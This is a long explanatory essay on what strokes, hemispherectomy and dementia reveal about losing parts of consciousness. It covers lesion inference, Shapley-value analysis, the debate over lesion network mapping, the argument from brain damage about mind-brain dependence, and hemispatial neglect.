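# What brain damage and dementia show about losing parts of consciousness

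## The question and the ideas needed to ask it

Brain damage often changes what a person experiences without ending experience. Strokes, operations, injuries and dementia destroy brain tissue or disconnect it from the rest of the brain, and since the nineteenth century neurologists have used the resulting losses to work out what different parts of the brain do. Philosophers and consciousness researchers are also interested in these patients, because they show what happens to a mind when part of its physical basis is gone. Most of them stay awake and still see, feel and want things, but their experience may differ a good deal from before, and some cannot describe it or do not notice the change.

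Scientific American's *Seeing the World in Half-View* describes Sally, who had a stroke in the right parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain. She remained talkative and intelligent, but she ate only the food on the right side of her plate and bumped her wheelchair into objects on her left. Her eyesight was normal, and when someone drew her attention to the uneaten food, she saw it and reached for it. Otherwise she seemed unaware of the problem. Neurologists call this condition hemispatial neglect.

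In *Half a Brain is Enough* (2000), Battro followed a boy named Nico from kindergarten to third grade. Nico had epilepsy that no drug controlled. When he was three years and seven months old, surgeons removed part of his right hemisphere and disconnected the rest. He never lost his speech, and he was walking within a few days. At school he reached the top of his class in spoken and written language. He limped, had trouble moving his left arm and could not see the left half of his visual field.

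People in the last stages of dementia do far less than either of them. *Management in severe dementia* (Brucki, Aprahamian and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a scale that clinicians use to chart the decline. Speech falls to about half a dozen intelligible words a day, then to a single word. After that the person can no longer walk unaided, then cannot sit up, then stops smiling, and finally cannot hold up their head.

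The amount of missing brain tissue is a poor guide to how a person behaves. Nico lost much more of his brain than Sally did, yet Sally is the one who behaves as though half of her dinner did not exist. The person with late dementia may have no single piece of brain missing, yet shows the fewest signs of awareness of the three. In each case, we can ask what the person no longer experiences and how anyone else could find out.

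### Experience, access and report

Phenomenal consciousness means having experience at all, in the sense that there is something it is like to have a toothache or to see red. Access means that information is available for a person's reasoning, report and deliberate action. The philosopher Ned Block drew this distinction in 1995, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) stresses that access usually depends on what a person could do with the information. Someone who has not mentioned the hum of the refrigerator still has access to it if she could mention it when asked.

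Experience and access, the ability to use and report what is experienced, normally occur together. A man with a toothache feels the pain and can also complain of it and ring a dentist. Brain damage is interesting partly because it might separate the two. In blindsight, patients with damage to the primary visual cortex respond correctly to things they deny seeing, so they seem to have information about those things without experiencing them. The reverse, an experience that the person can neither use nor report, is much harder to establish, and researchers disagree about whether it occurs.

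They disagree because their main evidence is what people report. Nobody can observe another person's experience directly, so investigators rely on behaviour, and they give priority to what people say about their experience because it expresses their own view of it. Todd Feinberg had studied patients with disturbances of identity for twenty years when he wrote *Our brains, our selves* for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and he relied largely on how they described themselves. He interpreted their descriptions as an analyst interprets a dream, looking for motives and beliefs the patients were unaware of.

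Brain damage makes this method harder to use, most obviously when it destroys language. Block, in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), points to people with profound global aphasia, who can neither produce nor understand speech. They plainly see and feel pain, and they make their wants clear much as a small child does before it can talk. A patient's silence is therefore weak evidence that experience has stopped. Investigators can look instead at other purposeful behaviour or, where that is scarce, at bodily responses. Over twelve days, Norberg, Melin and Asplund (1986), in *Reactions to music, touch and object presentation*, filmed two patients in the final stage of Alzheimer's disease and recorded their pulse and breathing. Both reacted differently to music than to touch or to objects. Their brains could still distinguish music from the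 other stimuli, though a change of pulse supports a conclusion about experience much less firmly than a verbal report does.

Even when patients can talk, their reports may not settle what they experienced. Block describes a man, G.K., who could identify an object on his left when it appeared alone but missed it when another appeared on his right, a condition called extinction. Geraint Rees and colleagues scanned him while he looked at faces. When G.K. denied seeing a face on the left, a region of the right temporal lobe that responds to faces was almost as active as when he reported one. He may have experienced the face without knowing it, activity in that region may be only part of what seeing a face requires, or some more general condition for experience may have failed. In each case G.K. would report no face, so asking him again cannot show which explanation is right.

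Block thinks that other evidence can resolve the deadlock and that people sometimes experience more than they can access. Others hold that access is part of what makes a state conscious. The choice between these views matters for nearly every patient with brain damage. If access is part of experience, a patient who can no longer access a piece of information has lost the experience too. Otherwise, the experience may remain even though the patient can't access it.

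### Content and state

The content of consciousness is what a person experiences, such as a colour or a pain. The state is the person's overall condition, such as wakefulness or coma. Berlucchi and Marzi (2019), in *Neuropsychology of Consciousness*, describe how neurologists historically attributed the general level of arousal to structures deep in the brain and particular contents to local circuits in the cortex.

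Arousal and experience can occur separately. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and are awake at times, but show no sign of awareness of themselves or their surroundings. Patients with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but may be able to move only their eyes, and doctors sometimes mistake them for unconscious. People also have experiences while they sleep. Berlucchi and Marzi cite estimates that dreams take up so much of the night that an average sleeper is unconscious for only about 44% of it.

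Sally is wide awake but unaware of the left side of things, so her trouble is with the content of consciousness. Alzheimer's disease is harder to classify. In *Understanding Alzheimer's disease as a disorder of consciousness*, Huntley, Fleming and colleagues (2021) argue that it disturbs both arousal and awareness, and they criticize the diagnostic criteria for dementia for leaving out awareness. The division between arousal and content is also less clear than it looks. Some researchers believe that structures below the cortex not only keep the cortex awake but also supply contents of their own, especially feelings.

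### The parts of the brain

The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain. It has two halves, the left and right hemispheres, and anatomists divide each into four lobes. The occipital lobe, at the back, contains the primary visual cortex. The temporal lobe, at the side, has areas for recognising faces, places and written words, and its inner part is important for memory. The parietal lobe processes touch and where things are. The frontal lobe is heavily involved in planning, movement and, usually on the left, producing speech. These assignments are approximate. Berlucchi and Marzi describe a region that matters for some ability as a "hub" in a wider organisation, and say the ability need not occur there alone.

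Each hemisphere mainly serves the opposite side of the body and of the visual field. This is why Sally's right-sided stroke paralysed her left arm, and why Nico lost sight on the left. A thick band of fibres, the corpus callosum, and some smaller bundles join the hemispheres. To isolate a hemisphere completely, a surgeon has to cut all of these, along with the fibres that run down from the hemisphere towards the body.

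The thalamus, deep in the middle of the brain, exchanges signals with the cortex and helps regulate wakefulness. Block cites evidence that different general anaesthetics all disable its connections. Below the thalamus is the brainstem, which leads to the spinal cord and contains several of the systems that keep the rest of the brain aroused. Damage to the upper brainstem can put a person into a coma, whereas surgeons can remove an entire cerebral hemisphere without the patient losing consciousness.

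The cerebellum sits behind the brainstem, under the back of the cortex. Textbooks associate it with coordinating movement, but it also takes part in language. *The cerebellum specializes for language* reports brain scans of a 14-year-old girl who was born without a left hemisphere. The right side of her cerebellum, which would normally work with the left hemisphere, still responded to spoken stories in a pattern close to the usual one (a correlation of 0.72). "Half a brain" is therefore a loose description of a child like Nico, who has lost the use of one hemisphere but keeps the brainstem and cerebellum.

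### How people lose brain tissue

A stroke kills brain tissue quickly when an artery is blocked or bursts. The damage covers the area that the artery supplies, which bears little relation to the boundaries between mental functions. Li and Malhotra (2015), in *Spatial neglect*, note that most strokes in the middle cerebral artery, the usual cause of neglect, affect several regions. This makes it difficult to attribute a symptom to any one of them.

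Surgeons know exactly where they have cut, but they operate on brains that are already ill. Nico's left side had been weak since birth, and his epilepsy involved much of the right hemisphere, so that hemisphere may have been contributing little by the time he lost it. Surgeons sometimes disconnect tissue but leave it in place. *Late plasticity for language in a child's non-dominant hemisphere* (Hertz-Pannier, Chiron and colleagues, 2002) describes a nine-year-old boy whose left hemisphere kept its blood supply after an operation cut it off from the other hemisphere and from the pathways down to the body. A hemisphere isolated in this way is alive but cannot produce speech or movement.

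In Alzheimer's disease and other degenerative dementias, the loss is gradual and widespread. Absence from birth is different again. The girl whose cerebellum the researchers scanned had a blocked artery before she was born. In *Language development and brain reorganization*, Asaridou, Demir-Lira and colleagues followed her as she grew. She was slow to start talking, but later scored in the normal range on a variety of language tests and exceptionally well at reading words. Strictly speaking, she has not lost anything, since she never had a left hemisphere to use and has no earlier experience for comparison. *Hemihydranencephaly*, a report on another patient with this kind of malformation, similarly notes that a child who has surgery has already lived for some years with two connected hemispheres, and that the lost hemisphere may have shaped the one that remains.

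Age matters because a young brain can reassign functions that an adult brain usually cannot. Battro warns that Nico's recovery depended partly on his age and the side of the operation, and that the result might have been worse if he had lost his left hemisphere later. The nine-year-old boy's left hemisphere handled language, and when surgeons disconnected it he became completely mute and could no longer read or count. Three months later he was saying a few words. Eighteen months after the operation he could form short sentences, but his verbal IQ, which had been 107 at age six and 91 at seven, was 48. After another year he spoke fluently, with grammatical errors. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) summarises another group's left-sided operations on six children aged four to eight. Their verbal comprehension returned to normal after three to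 eight years, but they remained weak in grammar and in producing sentences.

Being young does not fully protect a person's language from brain damage, however. According to *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language*, people whose left hemisphere was damaged before or around birth often develop language in the right hemisphere, and do clearly better than adults with similar lesions. But damage to either hemisphere later in childhood can leave lasting language deficits.

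The speed of the damage affects how to read the symptoms. After a sudden lesion, doctors can clearly compare the patient's abilities before and after, but symptoms in the first weeks tend to exaggerate the permanent loss, as the boy's total mutism did. Slow damage probably has the opposite effect, because healthy tissue has time to take over a job while the diseased tissue fails. Tests may then understate what the diseased tissue once contributed. This takeover doesn't always happen. The boy's illness had been advancing for more than three years before the operation, but he still lost his speech as soon as the surgeons disconnected the hemisphere.

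### Four separate questions

To ask what brain damage does to consciousness is to ask at least four things, and the answers can differ within one patient.

Which contents of consciousness has the person lost? Part of the answer is easy for Nico, who does not see what lies in the left half of his visual field. It is harder to say what Sally has lost, because she saw the food on the left of her plate as soon as someone pointed it out.

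Someone who has lost part of consciousness may or may not be less conscious overall. Losing the left half of the visual field need not make the right half fainter or the person less awake. In dementia, however, consciousness as a whole may decline. Huntley and colleagues report that arousal can fall in the advanced stages until patients respond less to their surroundings, although very rarely so far that they meet the criteria for a vegetative state. "Less conscious" is also ambiguous. It could mean that someone experiences fewer things, experiences them more dimly, or is conscious for fewer hours of the day.

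Whether the self survives depends on what one counts as the self. *The Seven Selves of Dementia* distinguishes seven forms, including an embodied self, the sense of being a body that perceives and acts. *Concepts of self in dementia research* connects the embodied self with habits and familiar ways of doing things, which can persist when a person loses their memories. Self-knowledge can also survive in an outdated form. Huntley and colleagues describe the "petrified self" of some people with Alzheimer's disease, who fail to update what they know about themselves and rely on an older picture of who they are.

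The last question is whether the person knows about the loss. When brain damage makes someone unaware of their own deficit, the condition is called anosognosia. In the Scientific American account, Sally said that she could move her paralysed left hand perfectly well. When asked to touch her nose with it, she picked it up with her right hand and lifted it towards her face. Awareness can also change while the deficit stays almost the same. *Unilateral Spatial Neglect After Stroke* (Salti, Formelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a 79-year-old woman who, five days after a stroke, knew that she had had one but did not recognise its effects on her. A week later she was more aware of her deficits, but her score on a test of finding small stars on a page had risen only from 8 to 13, against a cut-off of 51. Awareness can also be partial. *Awareness of the condition in people living with dementia*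 notes that a person may recognise a failing in one area of life and miss it in another.

Confusing these questions affects care. A resident who does not know that she is ill may seem to staff to know nothing, and *Development of an awareness-based intervention to enhance quality of life* warns that people whom staff presume to be unaware may be marginalised. In the fieldwork for *Developing the Senses Framework to support relationship-centred care*, some residents with advanced dementia rarely spoke but answered with a smile or a word of thanks when someone held their hand and talked to them. A word of thanks is a good reason to keep talking to a resident, even though it does not show whether she remembers her own life or understands her diagnosis.

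## What follows when damage is followed by a loss, and when it is not

When someone loses an ability after brain damage, neurologists usually conclude that the ability depended on the damaged tissue, an argument called lesion inference. A famous example is the patient H.M., who could hardly form new memories after surgeons removed the inner part of his temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. Studies of him by Brenda Milner and her colleagues led to the conclusion that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring memories. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) notes that researchers still use findings of this kind as a benchmark for other methods, because they give evidence about causes. When a scan of a healthy brain shows that a region is active during a task, damage to that region can show whether the task depends on it.

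### From a loss to a function

The inference has two premises and a conclusion:

- A patient has damage to tissue T.
- The patient has lost ability F.
- Therefore F depended on T.

Locating the damage is hard because most strokes spread across several regions and scans miss subtle injuries. The statistical analysis adds further uncertainty. *Methodological choices strongly modulate the sensitivity and specificity of lesion-symptom mapping analyses* reports simulations on routine scans from 959 stroke survivors, in which the settings of the analysis strongly affected how well it picked out the right tissue and ignored the rest.

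A poor test score after a lesion doesn't prove that the lesion caused it. Genon and colleagues point out that the patient may have had earlier strokes that nobody noticed, or may already have been declining. In a proper experiment, researchers would rule out such explanations by choosing at random who received the lesion.

Even when the lesion did cause the loss, it may have done so indirectly. Some lesions cut fibres that pass through the damaged area and connect other regions. *Spatial neglect after subcortical stroke may reflect cortico-cortical disconnection* raises this possibility for people who neglect one side of space after a stroke deep in the brain. The stroke may have disconnected areas of the cortex from one another without damaging the cortex itself. If so, the neglect doesn't show that the deep tissue was responsible for attention to that side.

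Damage can also disturb intact tissue at a distance, an effect that the neurologist Constantin von Monakow named diaschisis in 1914. Experiments on cats show how misleading this can be. A cat with damage to the visual cortex in one hemisphere stops responding to things on the opposite side. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) cites the finding that a second lesion can partly restore the cat's sight if it is in the other half of the brain, in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the eyes. Since more damage can bring back some sight, other tissue capable of supporting it must have been intact but suppressed after the first lesion.

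Recovery similarly limits the conclusion that F depended on T to a particular brain at a particular time. The nine-year-old boy who became mute when surgeons disconnected his left hemisphere was speaking fluently again two and a half years later. His speech depended on the left hemisphere at the time of the operation, but his right hemisphere later became able to produce it.

### Damage without a loss

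It is even less reliable to infer that a brain area had nothing to do with an ability because the ability survived damage to that area. Brains have redundancy, so two or more areas may be able to do the same job, and losing one of them may cause no deficit. Genon and colleagues give an example from memory research. People can remember that two things belong together by recalling each of them, or by having fused them into a single item. The first way is more likely to involve the hippocampus, so a patient with a damaged hippocampus might pass a test of this memory by fusing the items. Because of cases like this, some researchers now accept that an ability may have no brain area that is both necessary and sufficient for it.

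Textbooks assign the perception of movement to MT, a small area towards the back of the brain. Lugtmeijer, de Haan and Scholte (2025), in *Reply*, discuss 307 stroke patients who took tests of eight visual features. Nine had damage to MT, and five of those nine still perceived movement normally. Of the 25 patients who were bad at perceiving movement, 21 had no damage to MT. Lugtmeijer and colleagues conclude that seeing movement depends on widespread networks and does not require MT. In the same sample, however, damage to the primary visual cortex was very strongly associated with blindness in the corresponding part of the visual field.

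Lugtmeijer and colleagues were replying to Griffis and Boes, who had objected that a statistically weak association is not evidence against specialised areas and had recommended a test aimed at MT. The five patients show that a person can have a damaged MT and still see movement. But each hemisphere has an MT, a stroke usually damages only one side, and the best-known patient with motion blindness had damage on both. The five may have been using whatever MT they had left. Lugtmeijer and colleagues regard backup pathways and incomplete lesions as extra assumptions that defenders of specialised areas must make, but these assumptions are not far-fetched when the brain has two hemispheres.

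### Single and double dissociation

Researchers can strengthen an inference from brain damage by comparing two abilities. Suppose that damage to one area leaves a patient unable to see movement but still able to see colour. This is a single dissociation, and it suggests that the two abilities are at least partly independent. However, movement may just be harder to see, in which case any general weakening of vision would affect it first. A double dissociation adds a patient with damage elsewhere who cannot see colour but can still see movement. Difficulty alone cannot explain both patients, since movement would have to be both harder and easier to see than colour.

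Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that each area does its job alone. Inactivating certain areas on either side of a cat's brain makes the cat neglect the opposite side of space, which looks like a double dissociation. But Zavaglia and colleagues cite experiments in which inactivating both sides reversed the neglect, so the neglect must have come partly from an imbalance between the two halves of the brain. They conclude that, strictly speaking, one can work out what each region contributes only by testing every combination of intact and damaged regions.

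### A toy system

A three-part system shows why combinations of lesions matter. Suppose that F occurs only if part C works and at least one of parts A and B works. Removing C abolishes F, but removing only A or only B does not, because the remaining one is enough if C works. Removing A and B together also abolishes F, so someone who tested only single lesions would wrongly conclude that F depends on C alone.

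C may also contribute nothing to the content of F. Suppose F is the experience of seeing a face, A and B each hold the information about the face, and C only keeps A and B active. C is then an enabling condition, meaning that consciousness cannot occur without it, but it does not determine what the person experiences.

The results also depend on how one defines F. Suppose A supplies colour and B supplies shape. If F is having any visual experience at all, removing A makes no difference to F, though it greatly changes what the person sees. A test that checks only whether a patient is conscious would miss this change.

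Game theory offers a way of dividing the credit. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for players who earn a payoff together, and Zavaglia and colleagues apply it to brain regions. Let v(S) be the system's performance when only the parts in the set S are intact. In the toy system, v(S) is 1 if F occurs and 0 if it does not. If part i is not in S, the difference that adding it makes is

Δᵢ(S) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

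Now imagine building the system from nothing by adding one part at a time. With n parts there are n! possible orders. The Shapley value of part i is the average difference it makes across all of them:

γᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ Δᵢ(Sᵢ(R))

The sum covers every order R, and Sᵢ(R) is the set of parts that come before i in that order. Three parts can come in six orders, and in each of them one part makes F appear:

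| Order of adding the parts | Part that makes F appear |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C makes F appear in four of the six orders, so its value is 4/6, or 2/3. A and B each do so in one order, so each has a value of 1/6. The three values add up to 1, the performance of the intact system.

These scores correct the worst error of single lesions, which is to give A and B no credit. But a high Shapley value doesn't show whether a part carries content or is only an enabling condition. The table would be the same if C held all the information about the face and A and B were interchangeable power supplies.

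The calculation also requires a score for every combination of damaged regions, and hospital patients don't cover them all. Zavaglia and colleagues divided each hemisphere into eight regions, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations per hemisphere. They trained a machine-learning model on 148 stroke patients, roughly half with damage on each side, to predict the 256 scores, so the scores are only as accurate as the model's predictions. An earlier study they describe had only 23 patients for 11 regions, which give 2,048 combinations.

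The formula also assumes that performance depends only on which parts are intact, so it leaves out the patient's age, the speed of the damage and the time since it happened. Zavaglia and colleagues studied patients within 12 hours of a stroke. That left little time for the brain to reorganise, but the damage could still have lowered scores by affecting healthy tissue elsewhere in the brain.

### Most of the neurons, and no loss of consciousness

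The most striking example of damage without a loss of consciousness is damage to the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. In 2009, Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, with about 69 billion in the cerebellum and only about 16 billion in the cortex.

A few people are born without a cerebellum. In 2015 Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China who had gone to hospital with dizziness and nausea. She had not walked unaided until she was seven, and other people could not understand her speech until she was six. As an adult she walked unsteadily, slurred her words and had a mild intellectual impairment. She was married, had a daughter and could tell the doctors what was wrong. Adults who suffer damage to the cerebellum remain conscious, but they become clumsy and mistime their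 movements. In 1998 Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman reported that some also have trouble with planning, language and controlling their emotions.

The woman's brain had her whole life to reorganise. Adults with sudden damage have no such chance, so reorganisation is an unlikely explanation for them. Redundancy is harder to exclude, because the cerebellum might be like part A of the toy system, able to support experience but not missed while the cortex is working. But if the cerebellum could support experience by itself, people with widespread damage to the cortex should show some sign of experience. Instead, they can be awake without any sign of awareness, and having a cerebellum does not appear to help.

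Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi originated, offers a reason. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a single whole, so that dividing it would destroy some of its causal power. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026) uses the symbol Φ for the resulting quantity of experience. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) explains that the cerebellum is modular and mainly feedforward. Its circuits work side by side with little exchange between them, and signals mostly pass through in one direction. Its neurons therefore do not form one integrated whole, however many there are.

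This fits the facts, but nobody has calculated Φ for a real cerebellum. The number of possible states and divisions grows exponentially with the size of a system, so the full calculation is feasible only for tiny networks. The theory's standard examples have three to six on-off units. Albantakis argues that lessons about wiring carry over from such examples to larger systems. Neurologists knew that people can manage without a cerebellum long before anyone proposed the theory, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

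Albantakis notes that, under the theory, silent neurons may contribute to experience as long as their connections work. If so, destroying inactive tissue could change what a person experiences, even if a scanner showed the same activity before and after. This would be a problem for lesion studies. Researchers have begun to test whether silent neurons do contribute.

### Small lesions that cause coma

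Damage to a very small part of the brainstem can end consciousness. Fischer and colleagues (2016) compared 12 patients whose brainstem lesions had caused a coma with 24 whose lesions had not. Ten of the 12 coma-causing lesions touched one small region towards the back of the pons, the middle part of the brainstem, but only one of the other 24 did. Damage elsewhere in the pons can leave consciousness intact, as in locked-in syndrome. Berlucchi and Marzi explain that this syndrome usually follows a lesion in the pons that cuts the fibres carrying commands to the muscles.

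Such a critical spot is surprising because the brain has several arousal systems working in parallel, which start in different places and use different transmitters. According to Berlucchi and Marzi, any one of them is enough to keep an animal awake, and the only one it cannot do without is the system that uses orexin, whose absence causes narcolepsy. Destroying one system should therefore do little harm. But they think that coma-causing lesions at the top of the brainstem probably destroy the rising fibres of all the systems, which is like removing A and B at once. It is less clear whether the small region in the pons is another place where many fibres pass or has its own function.

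Many researchers think the arousal systems enable experience while the cortex supplies its contents. Björn Merker believes the upper brainstem produces experiences of its own, partly because of evidence from children born without most of the cortex. We would expect damage to the arousal systems to cause coma if either view were right. A lesion that abolishes all experience cannot show which contents, if any, the damaged tissue supplied.

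### Cortical wounds and lesion network mapping

Damage to the cortex can also make people lose consciousness. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* (Snider, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) examined 171 American veterans who had survived penetrating head wounds in Vietnam. Sixty-four had not lost consciousness, 91 had lost it for less than a day and 16 for longer. The damage was limited to the cortex and the white matter beneath it in 151 of the men, and none of the deeper wounds reached the back of the brainstem. Larger wounds and wounds on the left side were more likely to cause unconsciousness, but no specific site within the brain made it more likely.

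The men regained consciousness even though their wounds were permanent, so the missing tissue can't have been indispensable for consciousness. Something else must have failed while they were unconscious. Seizures or raised pressure inside the skull may account for some of the cases. Snider and colleagues also propose that the cortex may normally restrain certain serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, and that when damage removes this restraint, the cells may dampen activity across the whole cortex. In rats, small cortical lesions make these cells more active, and metabolism then falls across the cortex.

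They arrived at this idea through lesion network mapping. Researchers outline a patient's lesion, then use scans of healthy people, 1,000 of them in this case, to see which other areas tend to be active at the same time as the area damaged in the patient. They don't need to record the patient's own brain activity, so they can use ordinary hospital scans. *Lesion Network Mapping of Acute Neurological Deficits and Its Prognostic Value* applied the method to 565 stroke patients and seven kinds of deficit, including impaired consciousness.

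Snider and colleagues found that wounds that caused unconsciousness tended to be in areas whose activity falls when activity in Fischer's coma region rises. This held after they accounted for the wound's size and which side of the brain it was on. These areas included the claustrum, a thin sheet of tissue under the cortex, and regions at both the front and the back of the brain, so the map does not settle whether experience requires the frontal lobes.

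The data have weaknesses. Staff at field hospitals recorded a man as unconscious if he appeared to be and did not respond to commands, so some of these men may have been aware. The scans of the wounds were taken 35 years later. Men who died or never regained consciousness are missing from the sample.

The method has since been criticized. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, Martijn van den Heuvel became suspicious in December 2024 after noticing that a published network for psychosis looked much like those for addiction and depression. In *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) found that the resemblance came from the method's arithmetic. The healthy scans form a large table in which each row lists how closely one region's activity matches that of every other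 region. For each lesion, the method selects the rows for the damaged regions, then adds up or averages the rows for all the patients. If the lesions are widely scattered, the result approaches the sum of the whole table, so it mostly reflects how well connected each region is in healthy people, whatever the patients' symptoms. Ten scattered lesions are enough for this to start happening. Of 102 published networks, 78 showed a significant trace of this effect, and randomly placed lesions often produced nearly the same map as real ones.

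This criticism weakens some of the results on unconsciousness more than others. The map that features the claustrum shows areas where activity tends to fall when the brainstem region's activity rises in healthy people, so it contains little information about the wounded men. Van den Heuvel and colleagues say that such opposing patterns are a predictable feature of the healthy data. The main test is less affected because it compared wounds that did and did not cause unconsciousness, using a brainstem region chosen in advance. It used the same healthy data for both groups, so those data alone could not create a difference between them. But the activity of many regions rises and falls together, so it is hard to be sure that the brainstem is the one that matters.

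Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that two defenders of the method, Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, reanalysed their own data in response. Fox helped to develop the method and was one of Snider's co-authors. He and Siddiqi say that they already correct for the overlap by testing whether a network is specific to a condition. Van den Heuvel doubts that further testing can solve the problem. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London, takes a position between the two sides, and mentions a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict patients' deficits after a stroke.

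*Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tried a stricter version, comparing each real map with 10,000 maps made by moving the lesions to random positions. Lesions that had impaired vision still pointed to the visual cortex, and lesions that had caused amnesia pointed to the hippocampus, among other areas, but nothing remained for migraine. The method can evidently recover real networks for some symptoms, but the ten conditions in the data did not include coma or loss of consciousness.

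### Does brain damage show that the mind depends on the brain?

In *The Argument from Brain Damage Vindicated*, Gennaro and Fishman (2015) use brain damage to argue against life after death. Their central claim, the dependence thesis, is that nobody can have conscious experience without a functioning brain. Damage to particular areas takes away the ability to recognise faces, form new memories or feel fear. They argue that the best explanation is that all conscious mental activity depends on the brain, so destroying the whole brain must end it. They also argue from probability that mental impairment after brain damage is unsurprising if the mind depends entirely on the brain, but would be very surprising if the mind could operate independently.

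Most of the problems with lesion inference do not affect this argument, because it does not depend on which area does what. In the toy system, redundancy hides the contribution of A, but removing all three parts still abolishes F. The argument also does not require that the mind and the brain are the same thing. Property dualists, who believe that experiences have non-physical properties, can accept the dependence thesis too.

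The rival view is that the brain only transmits the mind. Brain damage might then prevent an intact mind from expressing itself, just as breaking a television set spoils the picture without harming the broadcast signal. The philosopher C. D. Broad criticised this idea in 1925, in a passage that Gennaro and Fishman quote. He argued that someone who loses his memory of certain events after a head injury is not secretly remembering them. If the memories return, it seems to him that his mind has changed, and not just his ability to tell people about the events. Broad also imagined a cheerful, kind man who becomes morose and murderous after an injury. On the transmission view, the man would still be kind, and his violence would be a distorted expression of that kindness. A defender could say that only very general capacities survive the damage, such as a bare power of remembering. Broad thought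 what remained would be too indefinite to call a mind.

J. M. E. McTaggart had already suggested a version in 1906 that avoids these objections. People may be unable to think without a brain while they have bodies, but only because having a body imposes that limitation, which ends at death. Stephen Braude compares the mind to a portable device that a power surge can disable while it is plugged in, but that can also run on its battery.

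Gennaro and Fishman reply that if the brain limited the mind, brain damage should improve people's abilities, but it makes them worse. This is too sweeping, because Zavaglia and colleagues cite cases in which people with damage to the nervous system do better than healthy people at a particular task. But these cases are exceptional, and interactions between brain regions can explain them, since damage to one region may release another from its influence.

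Their better reply is that McTaggart's hypothesis is compatible with any neurological finding, and that nobody has found anything corresponding to the battery. But if the hypothesis is compatible with every finding, brain damage cannot count against it. McTaggart's hypothesis and the dependence thesis predict the same symptoms in living patients, so the argument from probability works only against the view that the mind operates independently of the brain during life. The case against McTaggart is that he adds a second way of being conscious for which there is no separate evidence. That is a good reason to reject his view, but it depends on a preference for simpler theories, not on evidence from brain damage.

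## Hemispatial neglect: losing one side of the world

Sally, who ate only the food on the right of her plate, had hemispatial neglect. People with this condition fail to notice or act on one side of space, usually the left, and neither blindness nor paralysis explains the failure. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, they may shave or put makeup on only the right side of the face, dress only the right side of the body and write only on the right side of a sheet of paper. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* adds that they read only the right half of a page and wonder why the text makes no sense. Many don't realize they are leaving anything out.

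In many of these patients the eyes, the primary visual cortex and the areas that recognise objects are intact. Signals from the left therefore reach much of the visual system, yet the patient does not report what is there. The patient may experience nothing on the left, experience what is there without being able to use or report it, or have a faint impression that they cannot identify.

### Tests, frequency and lesion sites

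Clinicians mostly test for neglect with pencil and paper. In line bisection, the patient marks the middle of a horizontal line. Urner, Sarri and colleagues (2013), in *The role of prestimulus activity in visual extinction*, explain that people with neglect put the mark too far to the right. In a cancellation task, the patient crosses out targets scattered over a page. Urner and colleagues used a sheet of circles and crosses on which 30 had a small gap, 15 on each side. Patients with neglect typically miss targets on the left. Clinicians may also ask the patient to draw something or copy a drawing. Patients often draw a flower with petals only on the right and do not notice that half of it is missing.

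A single test can miss neglect because the condition takes several forms. Some patients omit whatever is to the left of their body. Others omit the left half of each object, even when the object is on their right. A patient may do badly at cancellation and well at bisection, or the reverse.

In 2004 John Ringman and colleagues reported on more than a thousand people with recent strokes. They found neglect in 43% of those with damage to the right hemisphere and 20% of those with damage to the left. Three months later the figures were 17% and 5%. Neglect of the right side is rarer and milder, although doctors may miss some cases because many tests don't check for neglect of one half of each object.

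A common explanation, described in *The Neural Correlates of Access Consciousness and Phenomenal Consciousness Seem to Coincide*, is that the right hemisphere attends to both sides of space and the left hemisphere only to the right side. The right hemisphere can therefore still cover the whole scene if a stroke damages the left hemisphere, but the left hemisphere can't cover the left side of space if the right is damaged.

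The classic lesion site is the lower part of the right parietal lobe, where it meets the temporal lobe. Damage to the right frontal lobe, the temporal lobe or structures below the cortex can also cause neglect, so it is probably not the loss of a single function from a single place.

### How neglect differs from half-blindness

Nico cannot see the left half of his visual field, a condition called hemianopia. The blind region moves with his gaze, so he can bring anything into view by turning his eyes or head. People with hemianopia usually learn to do this, but people with neglect do not, because they have no sense that there is anything further to the left to look for. Psychiatric Times' *Mental Representations and Unilateral Neglect* describes a patient who leaves the chicken on the left of his plate and eats it once a visitor has turned the plate around.

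Neglect also occurs without vision. *A novel computerized assessment of manual spatial exploration in unilateral spatial neglect* describes a test in which patients searched a touch screen by hand without seeing it. Of the 12 patients whom standard tests had identified as having neglect, four clearly neglected one side of the screen. The other eight did not, so in some people neglect may depend on having something to look at.

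The neglected region can move with an object. Ned Block's *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness* (2001) describes an experiment by Steven Tipper and Marlene Behrmann, who showed a patient two circles joined by a line, like a barbell. Words flashed up in both circles, and the patient failed to recognise those on the left. When the experimenters rotated the barbell until the left-hand circle was on the right, the patient missed the words on the right instead. A blind spot in the visual field could not follow the object in this way.

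Some patients have both conditions, which complicates research. I.P.J., the man Urner and colleagues studied, could not see properly in the lower left quarter of his visual field, so they showed him pictures only in the upper half.

### Biased attention or a damaged map

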